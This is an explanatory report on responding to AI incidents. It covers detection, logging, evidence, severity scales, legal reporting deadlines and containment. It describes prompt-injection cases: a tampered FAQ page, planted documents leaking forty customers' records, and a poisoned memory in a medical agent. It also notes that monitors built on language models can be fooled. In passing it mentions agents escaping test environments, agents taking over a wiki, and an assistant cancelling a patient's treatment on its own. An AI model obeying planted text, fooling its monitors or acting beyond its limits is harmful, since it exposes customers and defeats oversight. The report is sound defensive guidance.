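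The institute gives a hypothetical example in which one company supplies a language model, a second adapts it for call centres, and a third uses it to answer customers. An attacker alters a page of the third company's FAQ, and the assistant starts telling callers that all returns are free. The news spreads on social media, and so many returns arrive that the warehouse comes to a standstill. The first company reports that the model is working normally, and the second finds nothing wrong in its logs. Both may well be right, because the altered page belongs to the third company.

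Staff may not realise at first that an incident involves AI. The institute expects many AI incidents to reach responders as ordinary cybersecurity incidents, and to be traced to an AI system only when somebody analyses the cause. An analyst who sees an unexplained burst of outgoing mail at night should therefore check whether an AI assistant sent it.

### Where the first sign comes from

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends automated monitoring, human review, and channels for complaints and suppliers' alerts. The federal key practices add a channel for outsiders. Each source has different blind spots:

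| Source | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that read prompts and replies | Text that resembles known attacks or unsafe output | New wording; harmless-looking text sent to the wrong person |
| Unusual use of tokens or tools | Bulk copying, endless loops, a tool the assistant rarely needs | One bad action of ordinary size |
| People reading a sample | Common mistakes | Rare events |
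| Complaints from users and staff | Harm that somebody can see | Harm that nobody recognises, such as a biased refusal |
| Suppliers' alerts | Patterns across many customers | Faults in one customer's documents or tools |
| Reports from outsiders | An agent that has left its limits | Anything that stays inside the organisation |

A classifier is a program that labels text, here as suspicious or not, and is often itself a language model. Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, and suppliers usually count them for billing. A sudden rise in token use can mean that someone is copying data out through the assistant.

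Some of the most useful checks are much simpler. The reply about the late parcel needed one customer's record, but the assistant looked up forty. A rule that flags any reply drawing on more than one customer's record would have caught both versions of the leak, without any need to classify the text as hostile.

Checks on results like this one matter because many incidents have no attacker. In-Q-Tel counted 169 AI incidents that the media had reported between 1988 and 2021, and classed 95% of them as unintentional. The share of attacks may well be higher now, because nearly all of those incidents happened before companies let language models read strangers' e-mail, and the press probably reports visible accidents more often than quiet break-ins. Even so, a company that buys only an attack detector is not monitoring for a large share of incidents.

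Nobody knows how many AI incidents go undetected. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. Such a loose estimate suggests the companies' monitoring was poor.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In an invented example, a large service handles 1,000,000 interactions a day, of which 20 are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so each day it raises about 18 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones.

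| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | about 1,000 | about 1,018 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 998,980 | about 998,982 |
| Total | 20 | 999,980 | 1,000,000 |

About 1.8% of the alerts (18 of 1,018) are real. The share is low because attacks are rare, not because the detector is especially bad. Harmless interactions outnumber hostile ones by 50,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces far more alerts than the attacks do. Statisticians call this underlying frequency of attacks the base rate, and people who judge a detector by its accuracy tend to forget it. A detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.998% of the time here, which is more accurate than this one.

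If an analyst needs five minutes per alert, reviewing the day's alerts takes about 85 hours. Finding 18 attacks would therefore take eleven analysts working eight-hour shifts every day of the week, and they will also get used to dismissing alerts.

Reducing false alarms raises the share of real alerts far more than catching more attacks does. A detector that caught all 20 attacks would raise that share only to 2%. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless interactions instead of 0.1%, there would be about 100 false alarms. Then 15% of alerts would be real, and two analysts could review them all. So buyers should first ask how often a detector raises false alarms on their own traffic. The coalition likewise advises organisations to calibrate detectors against normal use.

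Staff can also decide which alerts to read first. The coalition would rank them by severity, by how far the damage could spread and by exposure to regulators. Suppose analysts start with alerts where the assistant went on to use a tool, and these include 16 of the 18 real alerts but only 50 of the false ones. About a quarter of these 66 alerts are then real, and one person can read them all in a day. The other two attacks are read later, which is reasonable if the assistant only talked in those cases, though it could have given somebody dangerous information.

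Random sampling is a poor way to find attacks this rare. A reviewer who read 1,000 interactions a day would come across a hostile one about once every fifty days. But if the assistant misstated the returns policy in 1% of its replies, the same reviewer would see about ten examples a day. The coalition recommends sampling high-risk operations, such as refunds, where a small sample is more likely to contain something serious.

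For a shop with 2,000 interactions a day and the same rates, the detector would raise about two false alarms a day and one real alert every four weeks. One clerk can handle that if she still reads each alert carefully after a month of false ones. All these figures also assume that the detector keeps catching 90%, but a filter that matches known attack text may do much worse when the wording changes.

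### Monitors that can be fooled

One obvious way to handle a thousand alerts is to have another language model sort them. Frontier AI companies already rely heavily on such monitors, and the Coalition for Secure AI suggests using AI to gather data for a first assessment.

But the same text may fool both the assistant and its monitor, so the coalition asks for strong security controls on any monitor built on a language model. It gives a similar warning about the AI tools investigators use afterwards and suggests running them in isolated environments.

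Experts told Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, that a combination of human oversight, technical controls and AI systems works best. The mail-order company could apply this by letting a monitoring model raise alerts but not close serious ones. The simple rule about customer records should run alongside the model, because the wording of an e-mail can't change how many rows the database returned.

*CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) describes CISA's Logging Reference Architecture, a guide for federal agencies. The guide treats the output of AI tools that analyse logs as derived data, not as the authoritative record. Agencies should keep the original record, link the AI's output to it, and save enough detail to let others reproduce or challenge the result. People should review any action with material operational, legal or privacy consequences. Responders need to apply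 this distinction carefully when an AI system is itself under investigation. A model's summary of the forty-record leak is derived data, but the e-mail that the assistant sent is original evidence.

The UK's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* (2026), uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute considers many monitoring techniques new and their limits poorly understood, and expects that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

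### What to log, and why

Once somebody has raised an alarm, the company has to find out what happened. The Coalition for Secure AI lists twelve fields that AI systems should log. Eight of them do most of the work in an investigation:

| Field | Question in the mail-order case |
|---|---|
| Time | When did the leak start, and in what order did things happen? |
| Identity | Which person or program made the request? |
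| Prompt | What did the assistant receive? |
| Retrieved documents | What else did it read, and could a stranger have planted any of it? |
| Tool calls | Whose records did it look up, and where did it send them? |
| Output | What exactly did the stranger see? |
| Model name and version | Did the model change shortly before the leak? |
| Session identifier | Which entries belong to the same conversation? |

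The other four are token counts, response times, the model's confidence in its answer, and measures of drift. They are more useful for noticing a problem than for explaining it. The confidence score is the least convincing. The coalition treats both very low and unusually high values as possible signs of an attack, but a model can be confidently wrong without any attacker.

With the eight main fields, the company can begin to tell the two kinds of leak apart. If a stranger planted a document, it should appear in the list of retrieved documents, and the forty lookups should come after the assistant read it. If nobody did, the lookups will follow an ordinary question about a parcel. In both cases the database will show that the requests came from the assistant's account, so the identity field should also name the person the assistant was acting for.

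The coalition's table of fields leaves out the developer's instructions to the assistant. The omission is probably an oversight, because elsewhere in the framework the coalition asks organisations to keep every version of these instructions and calls them essential for forensic work. But a team that logged only the fields in the table could not show what the developer had told the assistant to do, so it could not easily decide whether the assistant had broken a limit. A record of whether a person approved each action is also worth keeping.

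NIST still lists monitoring and evidence collection among its areas for future work, and organisations have to settle many of these details themselves, including how much each log entry should contain. Zorz reports that CISA warns that a log source can be fully connected and still be useless if the data arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps. If a log recorded "customer lookup succeeded" forty times without customer numbers, the company would not know which customers it had to warn.

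Investigators should also collect records from the systems around the assistant, such as the database's query log and the mail server's log. They can use these to check the assistant's own records, which matters most when an agent may have tampered with the assistant's records. The agent should have no way to edit or delete its logs. CISA treats the logging system as critical to security because an intruder who controls it can hide activity from defenders and corrupt the evidence.

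### Why the original output matters

An investigator can often reproduce a fault in ordinary software by repeating the same steps. A language model may give a different answer to the same input, because it usually chooses each token partly at random. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore calls it essential to save the raw output. Before the investigation begins, the provider may also have updated the model, and a colleague may have corrected a document the model used.

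Failing to reproduce an incident is weak evidence that the problem is solved. Suppose an AI assistant leaks records in 1% of runs on a certain input. Twenty reruns would then all look normal about 82% of the time (0.99^20).

Reruns can still help test an explanation. If the assistant misbehaves in thirty of a hundred runs with a suspicious document and in none without it, the document is very likely part of the cause. Engineers should run these tests on a copy of the system that cannot send real e-mail. They still need the output saved from the incident to know what the stranger received.

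### Copying before cleaning up

Some of the steps that stop an incident also destroy evidence of it. For an assistant that remembers earlier conversations, the coalition's containment measures include resetting its memory and deleting the conversation history, either of which could erase the text that caused the incident. The coalition therefore tells responders to make forensic copies before containment, including copies of the model's weights and any vector database (the index that many retrieval systems search). They should also record who handled the evidence and when, known as the chain of custody, so that the company can later show that nobody altered it.

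The mail-order company can't copy the weights of a rented model, but it can record the model's version and ask the provider that night to preserve its own logs.

Stopping the harm still comes before copying evidence. Taking away the assistant's e-mail tool deletes nothing, so the engineer can do that immediately, then copy the memory and the documents before resetting anything. If the only way to stop serious harm is to wipe something, the engineer should wipe it and accept the loss of evidence. A plan that marks which steps delete data saves the engineer from having to work this out during the incident.

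The original text may also survive in training data, because some developers train later models on what users type. The coalition wants these developers to be able to trace which inputs went into which training data. Without such a record, a developer could clean up the assistant and then train the next version on the same hostile messages.

### Privacy and storage

A complete log of prompts and replies is a second copy of everything customers have told the company through the assistant. After the leak, the log also contains the forty records, so a thief could take them from the log without using the assistant. The Coalition for Secure AI calls for privacy controls on prompt logs, and acknowledges that its forensics advice assumes there are no constraints.

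One compromise is masking, in which the logging software replaces names and addresses with customer numbers. Investigators can still work out whose data leaked, but few other people can. Another is to store a hash, a short code computed from a text that nobody can practically turn back into the original. Identical texts produce identical hashes, so a company that has found a hostile document can check which other sessions read it. But a hash doesn't reveal what an unknown document said, and changing a single letter of the text produces a different hash. A company could sensibly keep full text for a limited time, with access limited to a few people, and keep masked records and hashes for longer.

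Storage costs depend on what the system does. At 10 kilobytes per interaction, a million interactions a day take up 10 gigabytes, which is cheap to keep. An agent that reads long reports might use a hundred times as much. The company can save space by storing each document once and logging only its number, as long as it also keeps old versions. In the free-returns example, a log entry that pointed to the current page would not show what the system had read if somebody had since corrected the page.

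CISA's guide, as Zorz describes it, divides stored logs by how people need to use them. Analysts must be able to search some logs immediately. Others can go to cheaper storage for later retrieval. Logs that may serve as evidence must be stored where nobody can change them. The federal baseline is six months of searchable logs and one year of retrievable ones. A small firm doesn't have to follow it, but it is a better starting point than the software's default retention period.

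CISA also warns against storing records only in a single analysis platform, because such platforms often reshape incoming data and may discard details that seemed unimportant at the time. For an AI system, the full text of a retrieved document could easily be cut this way, yet it may be exactly what investigators need. The coalition recommends deciding what to retain while designing the system.

### Observability and controllability

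The Japan AI Safety Institute uses two criteria to judge how ready an organisation is for an AI incident. *Observability* is how well staff can follow an AI system's internal state, the basis for its decisions and the flow of its data. *Controllability* is how well they can limit the effects of what the system does. Observability corresponds to detection and analysis in the older NIST cycle, and controllability to containment, eradication and recovery. The institute calls the scheme AI-IRS ("AI Incident Response System") and intends it to supplement existing response plans.

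The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) sets out the four combinations:

| | Staff can control the system | Staff cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can observe it** | Ideal: they find the cause and contain it | Limited control: they see the problem but may be unable to stop it |
| **Staff cannot observe it** | Limited observation: they can stop the system but not find the cause | Unmanaged: the most dangerous state |

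The institute's most useful argument, which concerns the lower left box, is that staff who can switch a system off but cannot tell which part has failed will tend to switch off too much. If the mail-order company can see that one planted document caused the leak, it can remove the document and keep the assistant running. If it has only the outgoing e-mail, it has to suspect the documents, the lookup tool, the instructions and the model, and the safe choice is to shut down the whole assistant. In the free-returns example, the call-centre company suspends all its use of AI. In the institute's version with a better outcome, monitoring detects the altered page and the system switches to a backup.

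The argument is plausible, but the institute's only evidence is scenarios it wrote itself. It reports no measurements of how better visibility affects the length or scope of a shutdown. Stopping the whole assistant may still be the right decision in the first hour, when a pause does little harm and nobody knows the cause. Good records are more useful later, when the company wants to bring back the parts that were working.

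The institute also makes the task sound harder than it usually is, because it attributes much of the difficulty to AI that "autonomously updates and evolves during operation". Most rented language models do not retrain themselves as customers use them. The documents, the memory, the instructions and the version that the provider supplies do change, but a company can log all of these. It is much harder to work out why the model used them in a particular way.

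For the longer term, the institute imagines an "AI as an Incident Judge" that infers the cause of an incident, chooses the smallest effective containment and learns from the result. In one scenario, it does all of this before any person gets involved. That would be fast, but it fits poorly with CISA's advice that people review consequential actions. The judge would also have to read the same planted documents as the system it was judging, so they could mislead it too.

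A company can apply the two criteria without building any of this. For each part of its system, it can ask whether staff would notice a failure and whether they could stop that part without stopping the rest. The mail-order company can log every customer lookup, and it can stop the lookups by cancelling the database key. It can also record which documents the assistant opened, but if its software can't block a single document, the engineer may have to disconnect the whole document store.

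## When is an incident escalated, and who must be told?

The clerk with the forty records needs to know how urgent they are long before anyone can explain them. In triage, responders confirm that something happened, classify it, estimate how far it reaches and give it a priority. They can do this without knowing the cause, as long as they note which answers are guesses.

The clerk can confirm the leak in a few minutes by opening the sent message, checking the mail server's record to see that it left the company, and checking that the recipient had no right to the records. A complaint from outside needs more care because anybody can fake a screenshot of a chatbot's reply, but the company's own copy of the conversation usually shows whether the screenshot is real.

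She then classifies the event by its result, a disclosure of customer records, and lists the cause as unknown because nobody can yet tell whether it was an attack or a malfunction.

Forty is the minimum number of people involved. If the assistant answers 2,000 messages a day and a change to its instructions three days ago caused the fault, any of about 6,000 replies might contain a stranger's records. Until somebody has searched them, the entry should read "at least 40". The kind of data matters as much as the number. Leaking forty addresses from a stationery shop is embarrassing, forty from a pharmacy may reveal illnesses, and a single address can be dangerous if the customer is hiding from a violent partner. The estimate should also cover every system that the assistant's keys open, since the fault may have reached those too.

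Revision 2 of NIST's guide, since replaced by revision 3, told teams to prioritise incidents by their effect on the organisation's work, their effect on its information and the effort needed to recover, rather than in order of arrival. With an AI assistant, it also matters whether the harm is continuing. For example, a leak of forty records that has ended can wait while the team stops one that is still exposing a record a minute.

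### A severity scale for one assistant

A severity scale turns these judgements into levels, so the clerk doesn't have to argue for the engineer's attention. The following table is an unofficial example for the mail-order company, which should test the times in an exercise before relying on them.

| Level | Trigger | Who decides what to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low | A wrong or rude reply that exposed no data and moved no money | Head of customer service | Next working day |
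| 2. Moderate | A filter stopped a reply containing someone else's record, or the same level 1 fault occurred ten times in a week | IT manager | 4 hours |
| 3. High | Any customer's record reached someone else, or the assistant acted outside its written limits | Engineer on call | 15 minutes |
| 4. Critical | The engineer cannot stop the harm, the records of more than 1,000 people have leaked, or someone may be in physical danger | Incident commander, or the deputy after 5 minutes without an answer | 10 minutes |

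The time limit is the maximum time between a staff member seeing the trigger and someone making a decision. Repairs can take much longer. The case of the forty records starts at level 3 and moves to level 4 if the search of the 6,000 replies finds a thousand more people. Staff should be able to raise the level on suspicion but lower it only on evidence, because early estimates tend to miss things.

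Other organisations will set different escalation thresholds, and there is not yet an agreed severity scale to judge them against. NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to score severity but leave defining the scores to future work, even though an incident's severity may determine which of the agencies' practices apply. Two laboratories could therefore rate the same escape from a test environment very differently.

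According to *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, existing scales also lack adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm, and nobody has a practical method for adjusting a score when the people harmed are especially vulnerable. The example above has the same weakness. An assistant that talked a confused customer into ordering the same coat nine times would probably be rated level 1, since no data leaked and the customer placed the orders. The rule about ten repeated faults helps a little, but only within one company. Spotting the same fault across many providers' customers would require shared definitions and agreements to exchange data.

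### Deciding in advance who may act

The engineer has time to act within fifteen minutes, but not to ask permission first. At the end of November 2026, two US agencies urged organisations to settle such permissions in advance. Both were writing about attacks in which criminals or foreign states use AI to break into ordinary networks, and the victim may not run any AI.

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of 30 November, covers hacking software in which AI agents carry out stages of an attack. CISA had already responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators. The agency found that attackers use the same methods against the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more targets. It advises organisations to rehearse playbooks for these attacks, practise saving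 evidence quickly, and designate people who can take "preapproved and tested" containment actions.

The FBI started Countershift, a 90-day campaign across its 55 field offices, on the same day. The first of six recommended actions is to defend "at machine speed", which includes deciding which protections take effect automatically and who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service (Constantin, 2026, *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*). Two more actions cover the passwords and keys that software uses and the checking of updates. The rest cover impersonation, outages that disable recovery systems, and the risk of connecting AI tools to sensitive systems (Otto, 2026, *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*). Only the last is directly about AI that an organisation runs itself. The FBI also wants to hear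 from victims sooner, since many contact it only after the attack (Sanders, 2026, *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks*).

The FBI's *Countershift 01*, a seven-page guide to the first action, gives these times:

| What the intruder did | Time |
|---|---|
| Went from choosing a target to holding privileged access, in some intrusions | Under 3 hours |
| Moved beyond the first system reached, on average in 2025 | 29 minutes |
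| Stole data, in the fastest quarter of one firm's 2025 cases | 72 minutes |
| Began scanning for a newly announced vulnerability | 15 minutes |

The figures show that an intruder may finish before an approval process lasting several hours does, but they are less precise than they look. Otto points out that the FBI's announcement did not say how common the three-hour timetable was. The other three figures come from two security firms' own work, and there is no sign that AI ran those attacks.

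That lesson applies to the mail-order company because its assistant also works at the speed of software, whether or not there is an attacker. At 2,000 messages a day, it answers about 250 in the three hours it might take to wake a commander, find a lawyer and agree on what to do. Unlike the victim of a break-in, who must first find the intruder, the company already knows which system is misbehaving and controls it, so waiting for permission could easily be the longest delay.

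The FBI guide sorts decisions by who makes them. Some protections run automatically. The responder on call can use others without asking for approval. The person in charge of an essential service decides on any action that could interrupt it. That person writes down beforehand the conditions for taking the service offline and names a substitute. The guide's examples of these conditions are confirmed attacker control of the systems, data theft in progress and a risk to safety.

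At the mail-order company, the rule that flags replies drawing on more than one customer's record could also hold them automatically and alert the engineer. The engineer could have standing authority to stop the assistant by any method listed in the inventory. Closing the whole customer-service mailbox would stop the human clerks from working too, so the owner could reserve that decision. The company should also ask its provider the FBI's question about outside suppliers: what do they block on their own, what do they only report, and what will they never do without the customer's approval?

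A written list is no use if the switch doesn't work. The FBI suggests starting with one service, one everyday task and two existing protections. Staff trigger each protection in an approved test, check that it took effect and that somebody was notified, have a named person undo it, and then repeat the everyday task. The shop could ask its assistant for two fictional customers' records, check that the software holds the reply, release it, and then ask about an ordinary late parcel. In a separate exercise, the deputy makes a decision when the usual approver can't be reached. This is probably the more revealing test, because many plans name a deputy who has never had to decide anything.

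### The cost of a wrong shutdown

Acting early can disrupt essential services. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, gives the example of someone at a small water utility who receives an alert at 2 a.m. and may have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. The FBI warns that for some industrial and safety systems, a restricted mode, such as admitting only known users, is safer than a full stop.

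For simpler systems, a rough calculation helps. Suppose a pause costs *C* whether or not the alarm is real, a real incident does *D* in further damage if nobody pauses the system, and the alarm has a probability *p* of being real. Waiting then costs *p* × *D* on average, so pausing is cheaper when

*p* > *C* / *D*

Suppose another leak would cost the shop €10,000 (all figures here are invented). Pausing the assistant for an hour at night costs €50, because few customers are waiting, so a pause makes sense if the alert has more than a 0.5% chance of being real. At noon, an hour's pause costs €500, so the chance must be above 5%. In the earlier example of a detector for rare attacks, about 1.8% of alerts were real. An unchecked alert from that detector would therefore justify a pause at night but not at noon.

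When the clerk has the forty records on her screen, she is close to certain, and the engineer should pause the assistant at any hour. Holding a single reply for review costs perhaps one euro, so software can do that on every alert.

The weak point is *D*, which nobody knows in advance and which can be far larger than in a typical case. If one of the leaked addresses leads a violent man to his former wife, €10,000 is far too low. The formula also leaves out the effect of frequent needless pauses, which make staff distrust the alarm. Still, a manager can think about such figures far more calmly in advance than an engineer can during an incident at night. The FBI's advice, which fits the calculation reasonably well, is to start with narrow, reversible protections, set a review time for each, and decide beforehand which signs justify acting before anyone has confirmed misuse.

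### The duties to notify

Once the assistant has stopped sending mail, the company has to find out whom the law requires it to tell. NIST's slides from the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish reporting from information sharing. Reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a qualifying incident, while information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions. Voluntary sharing with CISA, for example, doesn't fulfill any of the reporting duties below. The slides also warn against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond.

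The table gives the position in early December 2026. It shortens the legal definitions considerably.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law (in force) | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data protection authority; also the people concerned, if the risk to them is high | Authority: 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible. People: without undue delay |
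| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (main duties postponed to 2027 and 2028) | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | National market surveillance authority | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (in force) | A serious incident involving the model | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In the Act: without undue delay. In the code of practice: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
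| CIRCIA, US critical infrastructure (final rule pending) | A qualifying cyber incident, or a ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours after reasonably believing it occurred; 24 hours after paying |
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, if life is in imminent danger | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger |
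| RAISE Act, New York (due to apply from 1 January 2027) | A safety incident involving a frontier model | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

For most deployers in Europe, GDPR matters most. Its definition of a breach expressly includes accidental disclosure, so the forty-record leak counts as one whether or not a stranger planted a document. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour notification deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches. A company that plans to notify within 72 hours will meet either deadline.

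The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and rating people's credit. An assistant that answers questions about parcels isn't on the list, but the company using it may well use another tool to sort job applicants. The provider of such a tool must report incidents to national market surveillance authorities, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

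artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026 as the start of that duty, and the European Commission wrote its draft guidance and reporting template with that date in mind. But the Council of the EU has since given final approval to amendments, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June. Obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty*. Since Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before those dates, though a provider should ask a lawyer about the interim period.

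The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks), those with "systemic risk". The Act doesn't set reporting deadlines in days for these models, but a voluntary code of practice does, and providers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines: 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment and for infringements of fundamental rights. The provider then sends updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

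CIRCIA has no binding reporting deadline yet. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

The two state laws concern developers of frontier models, which California defines by the very large amount of computation used to train them, and neither law would bind the shop. California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke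 such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many of the control incidents that the federal practices describe would therefore fall outside California's reporting duty.

### When the threshold is unclear

It is often harder to tell whether an event qualifies as a serious incident than to determine the reporting deadline, though deadlines get most of the attention. In September 2026, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious-incident report after the company's agents took over a German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds it hard to fit the event into the Act's definition, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and a dormant wiki full of agents' messages does not easily count as serious damage to property. The Commission did not say which article OpenAI had filed under, or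 when the report arrived.

Hennis, who works for a compliance consultancy, thinks the code of practice encourages reports in such borderline cases, because its signatories agree that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Under the code, near misses are also a reason to reassess a provider's safety framework, although the AI Act never mentions near misses. Reporting an unclear case early is usually wise, but the regulator may still follow up. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

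The mail-order company is more likely to be unsure about the risk to its customers. A stranger has received forty of their addresses by email, which is hard to call harmless, so the company should notify the data protection authority. It is required to warn the forty customers only if the risk to them is high, but warning them anyway would be sensible, since the messages cost almost nothing and the customers may know of dangers that the company doesn't.

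### One incident, several clocks

Suppose the company is in Ireland and there was no attacker. The provider, an American developer that has signed the code of practice, released a new model version that takes more actions without being asked. A hospital in another EU country uses the same version in a booking assistant, which cancelled a patient's treatment on its own, and the patient became seriously ill.

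| When | What somebody learns | Which clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 3 November, 3 a.m. | The clerk confirms that forty customers' records went to a stranger | The company's own 15 minutes; GDPR's 72 hours, which end at about 3 a.m. on Friday 6 November |
| Tuesday, 11 a.m. | One of the forty customers turns out to be living at a secret address | The duty to warn the customer without undue delay |
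| Thursday 5 November | The provider connects the patient's illness to its model | The code of practice's 15 days, which end on Friday 20 November |
| Monday 9 November | The provider's lawyers conclude that the illness counts as an injury from loss of control | Arguably California's 15 days, which would end on Tuesday 24 November |

The shop's deadline passes two weeks before the provider's, although both arise from the same model version, so the shop can't wait for the provider to explain what went wrong. GDPR allows the shop to send information in stages. On Friday it can report what happened, roughly how many people are involved and what it has done so far, and leave the cause open. Staged reports partly address the concern in the workshop slides about deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, provided nobody fills the gaps in the first report with guesses.

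Both companies could misjudge when their deadlines start running. European data protection authorities treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has affected personal data. They allow a short investigation first, but the shop shouldn't wait until its lawyer arrives at nine to start counting. If the provider had noticed the leak first while handling the records on the shop's behalf, GDPR would have required it to tell the shop without undue delay, and the shop's 72 hours would normally have begun when that message arrived. In California, a regulator could argue that the provider discovered the incident on Thursday, when it had the facts, rather than Monday, when its lawyers classified them, so a cautious provider would file by 20 November.

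The other rules in the table don't apply to this incident, but some would if the facts were slightly different. If the hospital were in the United States and the event qualified under CIRCIA once the final rule was in force, the hospital would have to report it within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred. After 1 January 2027, the provider might also have to report to New York. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the RAISE Act, the developer has 72 hours to report after determining that an incident happened. If it made that determination on Monday, the report would be due on Thursday, well before the Californian deadline.

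Escalation and notification depend heavily on who knew what and when, so one person should log when each fact arrived and who received it, starting with the clerk's discovery. The log should also record when each law's status was last checked, because dates can change. For example, a plan that copied the AI Act's dates in early 2026 is now wrong.

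## How is an AI system contained, repaired and returned to service?

When the engineer pauses the mail-order assistant at three in the morning, the leak stops, but customers keep writing in. Somebody has to decide how to answer them until the company finds the cause. Brennen (2026) warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a set of slides from In-Q-Tel, that finding the cause can take weeks. Brennen recommends that every AI system have a "Short-Term Containment Plan" before deployment that says what to do with the system during that time.

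Without an incident response plan, staff improvise and can do more damage than the attacker. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) describes three ways this happens to Amazon's customers. They stop an agent and corrupt data that other systems rely on, roll back a model and break the services built on it, or isolate a document index and take down the whole product. For example, if an engineer stops an agent halfway through a refund, the agent may have paid the customer without marking the order as refunded, so the next clerk pays again. Saul recommends that teams write down the options for each component, the business impact of each option, and who may accept that impact.

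### Containment by type of system

The Coalition for Secure AI matches containment measures to the system's design. It tells responders to consider the effect on the business but doesn't describe that effect, so the last column of the table is this report's addition.

| System | Containment | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | Stricter filters, limits on requests, less random replies | Answers to some harmless questions; speed for heavy users |
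| Chatbot with memory | Separate the sessions, reset the memory, delete histories | Everything they have already explained |
| System that retrieves documents | Quarantine the source, check what the search returns | Answers that depend on that source |
| Agent | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, cut permissions | Finished work; people have to carry out each action |

An emergency filter for a plain chatbot is quick to install but usually crude. If a pharmacy's chatbot blocks every message that mentions a dose, it will turn away many of the people it is meant to help. The coalition also suggests lowering the "temperature", the setting for how randomly a model picks each token. That makes replies more predictable, but if the harmful reply is also the most likely one, users will see it more often.

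Blocking the attacker is less effective when an AI system has memory. In one of the coalition's case studies, an attacker used ordinary conversation to plant a false record in a medical agent's memory. When someone else later asked about a patient's treatment, the agent gave the wrong grounds for it. Closing the attacker's account would have left the record in place. The coalition's playbook for this attack calls for suspending access to the suspect part of the memory, after which staff delete or relabel the bad records. Users lose more in a full reset, so it makes sense mainly when nobody can tell which records are bad.

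Quarantining one document causes little disruption. But if the company disconnects the whole document store, the model may answer from its training and invent a returns policy. It's safer to send questions about returns to a clerk.

Without tools, an agent can only draft text. As intermediate steps, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests switching to read-only tools or requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. It also advises changing the keys that the agent's connections use, though this can stop other programs that share them. NIST's draft security profile for AI, as described in Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asks organisations to define in advance the conditions for "disabling AI autonomy", which would leave the agent running under closer supervision. If an agent also retrieves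 documents, its retrieval needs to be contained as well.

Responders can also shut down only part of a system. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the software company MuleSoft sells a switch that halts a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. The engineer's blog post *Your AI Feature Needs a Kill Switch That Isn't a Deploy* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends a separate switch for each customer, because a damaged index often affects only one of them. A narrow stop is safe only if the logs show how far the problem reaches. If they don't, a sensible default is OpenAI's new rule for its own agents, which according to Axios requires responders to pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

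### Repairing the cause

Containment does not remove the cause of an incident. The Coalition for Secure AI divides repair into work on the data, the model, the deployment and the outputs.

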